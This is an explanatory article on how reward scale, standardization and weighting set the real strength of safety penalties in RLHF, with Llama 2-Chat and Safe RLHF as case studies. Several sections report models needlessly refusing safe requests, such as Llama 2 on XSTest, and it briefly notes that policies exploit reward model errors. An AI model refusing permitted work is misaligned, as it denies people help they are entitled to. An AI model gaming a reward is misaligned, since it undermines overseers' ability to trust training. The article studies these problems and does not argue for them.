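# Reward Scale and Normalization as a Safety Setting in Multi-Objective Fine-Tuning

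## How the scale of a reward sets the weight of a safety penalty

Multi-objective fine-tuning trains a language model on several scores at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then to answer in conversation, and then adjusts it by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses, a second program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. To set how much each of two scores counts, developers commonly multiply the safety score by a number λ and add it to the other score.

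That number is the *nominal weight*. Its effect depends on the scale of each score, because the scale multiplies the weight. Each score's scale depends on how its makers collected their data and trained the scorer. λ = 1 gives safety and helpfulness equal importance, and λ = 2 makes safety count double, only if a point of safety is worth the same as a point of helpfulness. Two teams can both set λ = 1 and end up with one model that answers most borderline questions and another that refuses most of them.

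### Training against a reward model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model's actions are its responses, and a *reward model* scores them. The reward model is usually a second language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. To train it, developers show people (or another AI system) two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit the reward model to thousands of these choices.

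A raw score is of little use by itself, because a 3 is good on a prompt where the policy usually scores 1 and poor on one where it usually scores 5. Training algorithms therefore subtract an expected score and use the difference, called the *advantage*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage multiplies each step of the update. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage changes the probability more. The expected score can come from a separate network that learns to predict it, as in PPO, or from the average over several responses to the same prompt. Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is called *standardization*, or whitening, and it gives a typical advantage a size of about 1 whatever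 the units of the reward. GRPO does this within each group of responses to one prompt.

Reward models make many mistakes. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts their accuracy on held-out human choices at 60 to 75% at best in common practice. A policy trained only to maximize their scores learns to exploit the errors, so developers subtract another term from the objective, a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the model it started as. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The larger β is, the less the policy moves from its starting point to gain reward. Many developers omit the penalty in the newer training of reasoning models.

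### What the scores record

The usual recipe for fitting a reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If responses a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a judge prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

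Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine this constant, called the *offset*. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the offset can even differ between prompts, because shifting the scores by any function of the prompt fits the data equally well.

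The size of the gap does have a meaning. Solving the formula for it gives r_a − r_b = ln(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that a judge prefers a to b. If 95% of judges prefer a, the fitted gap is ln 19, or 2.94. If 70% do, it is 0.85. The scale of a reward model therefore reflects how consistently its judges chose, not how much the choice mattered. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same gap.

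Agreement is an unreliable guide to importance. People rarely disagree about grave errors, but they also agree readily about trivia, and they disagree about safety in the borderline cases where the trade-off matters. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that learns only from better-or-worse choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because such choices don't show how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. They propose asking people what they would pay for an improvement instead. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, which took roughly 6–10% more time per example. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The comparison favors the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label it was tested on, but the result does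 show that the amounts were not just noise.

The scale depends on other incidental features of the training data. Where judges never disagree, the log-odds are infinite, and the fitted gap keeps growing as long as training continues. The mix of data matters too. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. The mixed models' scores clustered nearer to zero than the specialized models' scores, even on pairs that both kinds ranked correctly. A developer who swaps one kind for the other changes the strength of the signal, even if every weight stays the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Yet Lambert and Calandra note that developers normally use the raw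 score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### One borderline prompt

What does the scale do to the finished model? Write r_h for the helpfulness score, r_s for the safety score, π for the policy and π_ref for the starting model. Training tries to maximize the average of r_h + λr_s, minus β times the divergence between π and π_ref. For a given prompt this is an ordinary constrained maximization, since the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero leaves log(π/π_ref) equal to (r_h + λr_s)/β plus a constant, and hence

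π ∝ π_ref · exp((r_h + λr_s)/β).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) based a widely used training method on this solution in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for both rewards learned from preferences and rewards from automatic correctness checks. The solution describes the best possible policy, which a real training run only approaches.

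Multiplying both rewards by the same constant c multiplies the exponent by c, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) accordingly treats β as a factor that can be absorbed into the reward. Algorithms that standardize the total reward are an exception, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) works through a case where this removes a signal the designers wanted. Multiplying only the safety reward by c has the same effect as replacing λ with cλ.

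In a made-up example, a borderline prompt has two possible responses, comply or refuse, and the starting model gives each half the time. Complying scores 0.85 higher on helpfulness, which corresponds to 70% agreement that it is more helpful, and 0.5 lower on safety, which corresponds to 62% agreement that refusing is safer. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is higher for complying by (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.7, so the trained model complies σ(0.7) ≈ 67% of the time.

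Doubling the scale of the safety model raises the safety loss to 1.0. With λ still at 1, the exponent becomes (0.85 − 1.0)/0.5 = −0.3, and the model complies about 43% of the time. Clearer labeling instructions would be enough to double the gap in this way if they raised agreement on such prompts from 62% to 73%.

Suppose instead that the prompt is plainly harmful. Complying again gains 0.85 in helpfulness but loses 2.94 in safety, because 95% of judges find refusal safer.

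| Scale of the safety model (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | Complies with the borderline prompt | Complies with the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 77% | 22% |
| As fitted | 67% | 1.5% |
| Doubled | 43% | below 0.01% |

Halving the scale greatly increases harmful compliance. Doubling it removes the last 1.5 points of harmful compliance but also lowers compliance with the borderline prompt by 24 points. The numbers would be more extreme with a weaker KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the higher total, so it always complies with the borderline prompt at the fitted scale and never does at the doubled scale.

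*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, doubling the safety scale is equivalent to counting every piece of safety evidence twice.

Adding log-odds also lets a good score on one property offset a poor score on the other. Wang and colleagues compare two responses against reference responses. The first wins 90% of comparisons on each property, while the second wins 99% on one property but only 45% on the other. Their summed log-odds are equal, at about 4.39, so training on the sum does not favor the response that is good at both.

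### Over-refusal and its measurement

An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a request that is safe to answer. Lambert and Calandra give a well-known case in which Meta's Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for this behavior. It has 250 safe questions that are worded like unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent acts in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, often made with minimal edits, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These are necessary because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

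Röttger and colleagues read every answer and sorted it into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model declines and then answers anyway. In late 2023, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. A Mistral AI model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with more of the unsafe questions than any other model. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and refused all but one of the unsafe questions.

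Later work mostly replaces the human readers with software. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier for harmful content cannot find over-refusals, because a needless refusal is harmless text, so the study searches for typical refusal phrases instead. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses WildGuard, a model that can label a response as a refusal, and computes the over-refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts only. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusal rates on both the safe and the unsafe prompts, which is more informative. A model trained for that study on fixed refusal texts refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

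A model's over-refusal rate can differ widely between tests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found several models that refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another collection of borderline prompts. It also compared two automatic judges, which agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance in borderline cases (0.36). So when a new reward setting appears to reduce needless refusals without making the model less safe, the evidence for fewer refusals is usually stronger than the evidence for unchanged safety.

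### Effective weight

The two-response example fixes the score gaps in advance, but in a real run the algorithm compares whatever responses the policy produces. A reward influences the update only to the extent that its scores differ across those responses. A reward's *spread* is the standard deviation of its scores over the compared responses. Its *effective weight* is its nominal weight times its spread, relative to the same product for the other rewards. If helpfulness has a spread of 2 and safety a spread of 0.5, λ = 1 gives safety a quarter of the influence of helpfulness, and λ = 4 makes them equal.

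A correlation makes this precise. Let R_1, R_2 and so on be the rewards with their nominal weights already multiplied in, σ_i the spread of R_i (the subscript distinguishes it from the logistic function), and σ the spread of the total. The covariance of R_i with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with all the other rewards. Dividing by the two spreads gives

correlation of R_i with the total = (σ_i² + sum of covariances with the other rewards)/(σ · σ_i).

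Standardizing the total doesn't change its correlation with each reward, so the formula also gives the correlation between the advantage and each reward. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO with large groups of responses. For two uncorrelated rewards with spreads 1 and 5, the total has spread √26 ≈ 5.10. The advantage's correlations with the two rewards are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98, so it almost entirely reflects the second reward.

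Helpfulness and safety are usually correlated, and on borderline prompts the correlation tends to be negative. If the spreads stay at 1 and 5 but the rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −2.5, the total's spread is √21 ≈ 4.58, and the first reward's correlation with the total becomes (1 − 2.5)/4.58 = −0.33. Responses that do better on the first reward then tend to get a negative advantage. If that reward is safety, training on the sum makes the model less safe, even though safety has a positive weight. With these spreads, this happens whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −0.2.

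Three or more rewards with equal spreads can still differ in their influence on the sum. A reward has more influence when it correlates positively with the others, as *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows for sums of standardized scores in general. For example, two standardized, uncorrelated rewards for helpfulness and safety each have a correlation of 0.71 with their sum. If a third standardized reward, for writing quality, is added that correlates at 0.8 with helpfulness and not at all with safety, the safety reward's correlation with the sum falls to 0.47, while the other two rewards each have a correlation of 0.84.

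Statisticians encountered this problem long before language models, in rankings that add up several indicators. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six such indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, an indicator's declared importance differed greatly from its measured influence on the result. Because the indicators were correlated, often no set of nonnegative weights could achieve the declared importance, so re-tuning the coefficients may not fix the problem.

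Safety penalties are especially likely to have a small spread. *RVPO* (2026) observes that when developers sum raw rewards, those with wide or unbounded scales dominate the advantage and can drown out small, rare or yes-or-no penalties. Suppose a penalty of 1 applies to one response in a hundred. Its spread is √(0.01 × 0.99), about 0.1. Averages like this understate the penalty's effect when the bad response appears, because that response takes the full penalty. But only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain one, and in the other 92% the safety reward contributes nothing to the comparison.

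*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward model's scores have low variance over the policy's responses, however accurately the model ranks them. It also shows that the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the effective weight a developer measures at the start of training may not hold later, when the policy writes different responses and the scores shift.

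### Where the offset cancels

A reward offset that depends only on the prompt is harmless as long as every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by such an offset lead to the same preferences and the same best policy under a KL penalty. The offset multiplies the unnormalized probability of every response by the same factor, which cancels in normalization. Subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt also removes the offset.

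The offset stops being harmless when a developer gives a particular score a meaning. For example, a rule that treats every response with a safety score below zero as unsafe depends on where zero lies, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine. Rafailov and colleagues mention that some earlier projects shifted their reward models to an average of zero. This at least makes the zero point known. Wang and colleagues stress that any nonlinear transformation of the scores also depends on the offset.

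When rewards are multiplied together, the ranking of responses can depend on where each reward's zero point is set. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 1 and 1.5. A has both the larger sum (3 against 2.5) and the larger product (2 against 1.5). Adding 3 to both helpfulness scores doesn't change the preferences they represent, and A still has the larger sum, but B now has the larger product (6 against 5).

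Standardizing scores across prompts also reduces the effective weight of a safety reward whose offset varies widely between prompts, even when it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. Suppose two responses to one prompt have safety scores of 4 and 5, and two responses to another have −1 and 0, so the gap is 1 for both prompts. Standardized within each prompt, both pairs become −1 and +1. Standardized over all four together, they become roughly 0.8 and 1.2 for the first prompt and −1.2 and −0.8 for the second, so even the worse response to the first prompt gets a positive advantage. Over many samples, the effect of these shifts cancels, because adding a constant to every advantage for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. The effect of dividing by a larger standard deviation remains. The differing offsets raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.55, which shrinks the gap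 between the better and worse responses from 2 to about 0.4.

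## Llama 2-Chat: switching between a safety and a helpfulness reward model

A developer can also combine two rewards without adding them. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of conversational models with up to 70 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, each response received either a safety score or a helpfulness score. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the whole rule, including its threshold and KL coefficients. Meta's later models use other recipes, but this rule shows how the scale of two reward models can set a trade-off even without an explicit weight.

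### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote prompts, chose between two responses to each, and marked how much better the chosen one was. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. For the safety comparisons, they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

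Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. A single model would have to recognize adversarial prompts as well as pick the better response. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed slightly more often, 64.5% to 62.8%. These figures show some specialization, but they don't compare the two models with a single model trained on all the data.

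The two models can give the same text very different scores. A response explaining how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on scales from 0 to 1. A refusal to help a user sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

### The rule step by step

Let R_s be the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score. The combined score R_c is

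R_c = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15; otherwise R_c = R_h.

The reward is then whiten(logit(R_c)), minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score for responses to those prompts and for any other response with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it is the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89, meaning 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, and a recall of 0.55, meaning it caught 55% of the unsafe responses. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90% of them but produced more false alarms.

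The logit, ln(R/(1 − R)), reverses the logistic function that maps the reward model's raw output to a range of 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.15 becomes −1.73 and 0.95 becomes 2.94. The logit enlarges differences near the ends of the scale, so scores of 0.95 and 0.99, which are only 0.04 apart, have logits that are 1.65 apart.

Meta then whitened these values to improve stability and balance them properly with the KL penalty, which is weighted by β. Meta retrained its reward models between rounds, and a β that suits one reward model can be far too weak or too strong for another with a different scale. With whitening, β always applies to rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and to 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models.

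These are weak penalties. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward would raise the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of e^100 if it scored one standard deviation higher. No real run comes near that. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and decided when to stop by testing on held-out prompts, so stopping early probably limited the policy's change more than β did. How far a response's probability has moved by the time training stops depends on the size of its advantage, and therefore on the scale of the scores.

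The whitened reward shaped only the last part of training, because Meta introduced PPO only after the fourth version of the chat model. Until then, Meta used *rejection sampling*, which meant generating several responses to a prompt, picking the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on it. This method depends only on the order of the scores, which neither the logit nor whitening changes.

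### How the switch sets the trade-off

Helpfulness has an effective weight of zero on tagged prompts, and safety has an effective weight of zero on all other prompts as long as every response has a safety score of at least 0.15. The tags are therefore a powerful safety setting, although they look like a data detail.

Two responses scored by Touvron and colleagues show how much a safety tag can matter. The user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who considers pineapple on it an abomination, and invites her out for a slice. One response accepts and scores 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The other declines, objecting to the word "abomination", and scores 0.70 and 0.04. If the prompt has no safety tag, the rule compares the helpfulness scores and the acceptance wins by 4.84 on the logit scale. Tagging the prompt switches the comparison to the safety scores,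 and the refusal wins by 0.52. If Meta's tagging had reacted to sensitive words, the rule would have rewarded needless refusals of harmless prompts that contain them.

Helpfulness still has some indirect influence on tagged prompts, because a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness comparisons. These comparisons improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

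Untagged prompts have the opposite weakness. On the safety test set, the threshold misses 45% of unsafe responses, and the rule rewards responses it misses for helpfulness alone. On an untagged prompt, the Ponzi scheme explanation would pass the threshold with its safety score of 0.21 and be rewarded for its helpfulness score of 0.98.

False alarms could also make up a larger share of the responses caught on ordinary prompts than the precision of 0.89 suggests, because that precision was measured on adversarial prompts. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 5% of its safe responses fell below the threshold. If that rate also held for everyday questions, and 1% of the responses to them were unsafe, more than 90% of the responses below the threshold would be safe. The real rate for everyday questions is probably lower than 5%,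 since few responses to them resemble unsafe ones.

The score also jumps at the threshold. For an untagged prompt and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90, the logit is 2.20 if the safety score is 0.16 but −1.82 if it is 0.14. A difference of 0.02 in the safety score, well within the error of a reward model, lowers the logit by about four.

For an unhelpful response, the jump goes the other way. The pizza refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.04, so without a tag its logit is −3.18. An offensive answer to the same prompt with a safety score of 0.10 would get a higher logit, −2.20. On untagged prompts, the rule can therefore score an unsafe answer above a harmless but useless one. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the combined reward as approximately a product of a safety term and a helpfulness term, which has no such jump.

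Comparisons like this one also depend on each reward model's offset, which no longer cancels because one response can have a safety score and the other a helpfulness score. Adding a constant to every raw helpfulness score can therefore change which response scores higher. Meta trained the safety model with an additional loss term for telling safe responses from unsafe ones, which gives its scores a meaningful midpoint that the helpfulness scores lack.

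### Whitening after the two scores are combined

Whitening sets the overall spread of the mixed scores, but not the spread of the safety scores relative to the helpfulness scores. The invented batch below has two responses to each of three prompts, to show the gap in score between them. Meta's PPO generated one response per prompt, in batches of 512. The last column shows the result of doubling the helpfulness model's raw outputs, which leaves its rankings unchanged.

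| Prompt | Response | R_s | R_h | Logit of the score used | Whitened | Whitened, helpfulness scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tagged) | Refuses | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A (tagged) | Complies | 0.20 | 0.95 | −1.39 | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| B (untagged) | Good answer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| B (untagged) | Poor answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.96 |
| C (untagged) | Just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
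| C (untagged) | Just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | −1.82 | −1.22 | −1.00 |

Prompts A and B initially have similar effects on the policy, with whitened gaps of 1.85 and 1.96. Doubling the helpfulness scale raises B's gap to 2.45 and lowers A's to 1.16. This weakens the training signal to refuse prompt A by more than a third, although the safety model, tags, threshold and β are unchanged. C's gap stays near 2 and is larger than A's in both columns, even though C's two responses hardly differ.

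PPO's second network, which predicts the expected score, can compensate for part of this by learning that one kind of prompt usually scores higher than another. Subtracting its prediction removes that difference, but the gaps between responses to the same prompt remain distorted.

Routine choices in training a reward model can change its scale in this way. Meta added a *margin* to the loss, which requires a larger score gap when one response is clearly better. In tests on the helpfulness model, average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with a small one and 62.9% with a large one. A developer who compared only accuracy would see almost no difference between the three models, but the margin moved scores toward the extremes and split them into two clusters, most strongly when it was large. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work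 on calibrating rewards.

### Safety data and needless refusals

Touvron and colleagues measured how additional safety data affects a model. They trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

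Averages can hide refusals that are rare or concentrated on certain prompts, so the team also trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the needless ones. As the amount of safety data increased, the rate of needless refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, or from one case to eight. It rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, which contained alarming words but asked for nothing unsafe. When one of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, the model gave a warning about crack cocaine.

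The released 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on XSTest varied widely by type of question. Röttger and colleagues found that it refused most often when a question used violent wording in a harmless setting, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. With Meta's original system prompt, the model fully refused 24 of these 25 questions and partly refused the other. Without the prompt, it fully refused 15. It did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe questions, with or without the prompt. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism.

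None of these results shows that the reward rule was the cause. Meta introduced the safety-data experiment as a study of the reinforcement learning stage, but it trained the six models with its recipe for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't involve the rule. Both setups in the XSTest comparison used the same model parameters, so the system prompt alone accounts for the difference in full refusals of safe questions (38% with it, 14% without). Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Meta's safety data, but they couldn't check because the data aren't public.

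Another part of Meta's training may also have contributed to the refusals. Meta added a safety instruction before adversarial prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. This made some answers vague and turned others into needless refusals, so Meta kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original. Isolating the effect of the reward rule would require retraining the same model with different tags, a different threshold or separate whitening, and comparing the refusals.

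### Meta's later models

A year later, Meta no longer used PPO or separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model for different capabilities, trained without the margin, which had brought less and less benefit as the data grew. In each of six rounds, Meta used this model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without scoring new ones. The team had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power and performed better. The reward model only filters responses, as RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* notes, so doubling its scores would not change which response is picked.

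The safety trade-off now depended on the mix of training examples. Meta varied the proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples and tracked the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, so a proportion tuned on one model, like a reward weight, doesn't transfer reliably to another.

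With Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta returned to reinforcement learning on fresh responses. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), as quoted on the reference page *llama 4*, describes light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can constrain a model too much. It is still trying to reduce needless refusals in its newer Muse line. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives Muse Spark a false-refusal score of 8.0 on OR-Bench, close to GPT-5.4 at 8.3 but well above Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.1.

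## Safe RLHF: a fixed penalty weight against an adjusted one

A developer can set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm raise or lower the weight of the safety penalty until the policy meets that limit, instead of choosing the weight directly. The weight λ is then a *Lagrange multiplier*, a standard tool for maximizing one quantity while holding another below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. The Peking University group fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, and compared an adjusted weight with seven fixed ones.

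### A cost model with a trained zero point

Crowdworkers marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and as unsafe otherwise. They also ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Separating the two made them agree more often, on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

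The helpfulness comparisons went into an ordinary reward model with score R. The safety data went into a *cost model*, a reward model for harm whose score c is higher for more harmful responses. For a pair in which response a is more harmful than response b, the cost model's loss is

−ln σ(c_a − c_b) − ln σ(s_a·c_a) − ln σ(s_b·c_b),

where s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The term with c_a − c_b is the Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the offset. The terms with s push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. They have the same effect as comparing every response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border and costs zero. Adding 10 to every score would now greatly increase the loss on safe responses, so the data determine the offset.

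### From a limit on harm to a weight

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead. The policy should maximize the average of R while the average of c stays at or below a threshold t. The Lagrangian form of this problem is

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: average R − λ·(average c − t).

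If the average cost is above t, a larger λ always makes the total worse, without limit. Only policies that meet the threshold escape this, so the best policy for the combined problem is also the best one within the limit. Training approximates the solution by alternating between the two variables. After each policy update, it changes λ by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average c − t),

where α is a learning rate and the average is a moving one over recent responses. If λ = 1, α = 0.01 and the average cost is 2 points too high, λ rises by 2%. When the average cost is below the threshold, λ falls and helpfulness regains influence.

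The policy update uses (R − λc)/(1 + λ). The division makes the weights on helpfulness and cost sum to one. At λ = 1 each gets half, and at λ = 9 helpfulness gets 0.1 and cost 0.9. Without the division, a large λ could make the updates large enough to destabilize training. Dai and colleagues also attached half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division the penalty's strength is β/2 for any λ. The division also limits the pressure for safety, because the weight on cost can approach one but never exceed it. If a policy trained on cost alone would still miss the threshold, λ keeps growing with almost no further effect.

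The group ran the procedure three times, with new responses and new reward and cost models in each round.

| Setting or result | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold t for the average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Adjusting λ thus replaced one setting, the weight, with three others, and the group changed each of them at least once.

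### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still produced smaller gains than the adjusted multiplier.

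In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match an adjusted one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that with a KL penalty, and as long as some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, solving the constrained problem reduces to finding one number, λ*. The best policy is then the one that a fixed weight of λ* would produce, so at the optimum the only benefit of adjusting the weight is having found λ*.

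Several things could explain why no fixed weight did as well as the adjusted one. The best value may lie between those tested, or changing λ during a run may help a policy that never reaches the optimum. The formula for the fixed-weight runs also lacks the division by 1 + λ. If the runs followed it literally, a weight of 100 multiplied the cost term by 100 relative to the KL penalty, so the runs with high weights differed in the relative strength of that penalty as well as in the balance between helpfulness and safety.

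The judge is another possible weakness. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of several models and found a correlation of 0.73 between the two ratings, compared with only 0.13 when they used reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF group. A judge that merges the two qualities is poorly suited to measuring a trade-off between them. GPT-4 may separate them better than GPT-4o-mini does, but there are no human ratings to confirm the sweep's results.

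People did judge the main result. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the responses from the model after round three. The prompts came from the researchers' own evaluation set, which covered the 14 harm categories and included attacks they had written themselves. Helpfulness also rose on the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into a rating, by 364 points according to human evaluators and by 245 according to GPT-4.

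This fall is strong evidence for the whole procedure but only weak evidence that adjusting λ helped, because the group also collected new preference data, added adversarial prompts and made the threshold stricter between the first and last measurements. Safe RLHF reports no three-round run with a fixed weight.

### What happens when the cost scores change

Suppose a new cost model ranks responses as the old one did but doubles every score. With a fixed weight, the penalty for harm doubles. With an adjusted weight and a threshold of zero, the limit stays the same, because doubling the average cost doesn't change whether it is at most zero. The weight λ settles at half its former value, so the product λc is unchanged.

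Rescaling the cost still affects how fast the penalty changes and how strong it is at the start. The usual rule for a Lagrange multiplier adds α·(average c − t) to λ at each step. Doubling the cost scale doubles this step, and each unit of λ also penalizes harm twice as much, so the penalty changes four times as fast. The logarithmic rule in Safe RLHF avoids most of this because its step depends on the product of λ and the cost. But a run that still starts at λ = 1 starts with a penalty twice as strong.

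The other side effect comes from the division by 1 + λ. If λ settles at 0.5 instead of 1, the divisor falls from 2 to 1.5. The smaller divisor makes the reward and the penalty a third larger relative to the KL penalty, as if the developer had lowered β by a quarter.

Rescaling the costs changes how strict any nonzero threshold is. On a doubled scale, a threshold of −3 is only as strict as −1.5 was before. In a well-calibrated cost model, a score of −3 means a 95% probability that annotators would call the response safe, and −1.5 means 82%. Dai and colleagues used a threshold of −3 in rounds two and three, each with a new cost model. From round two on, they also added a term to the cost model's loss that pulls scores toward zero, which makes −3 harder to reach.

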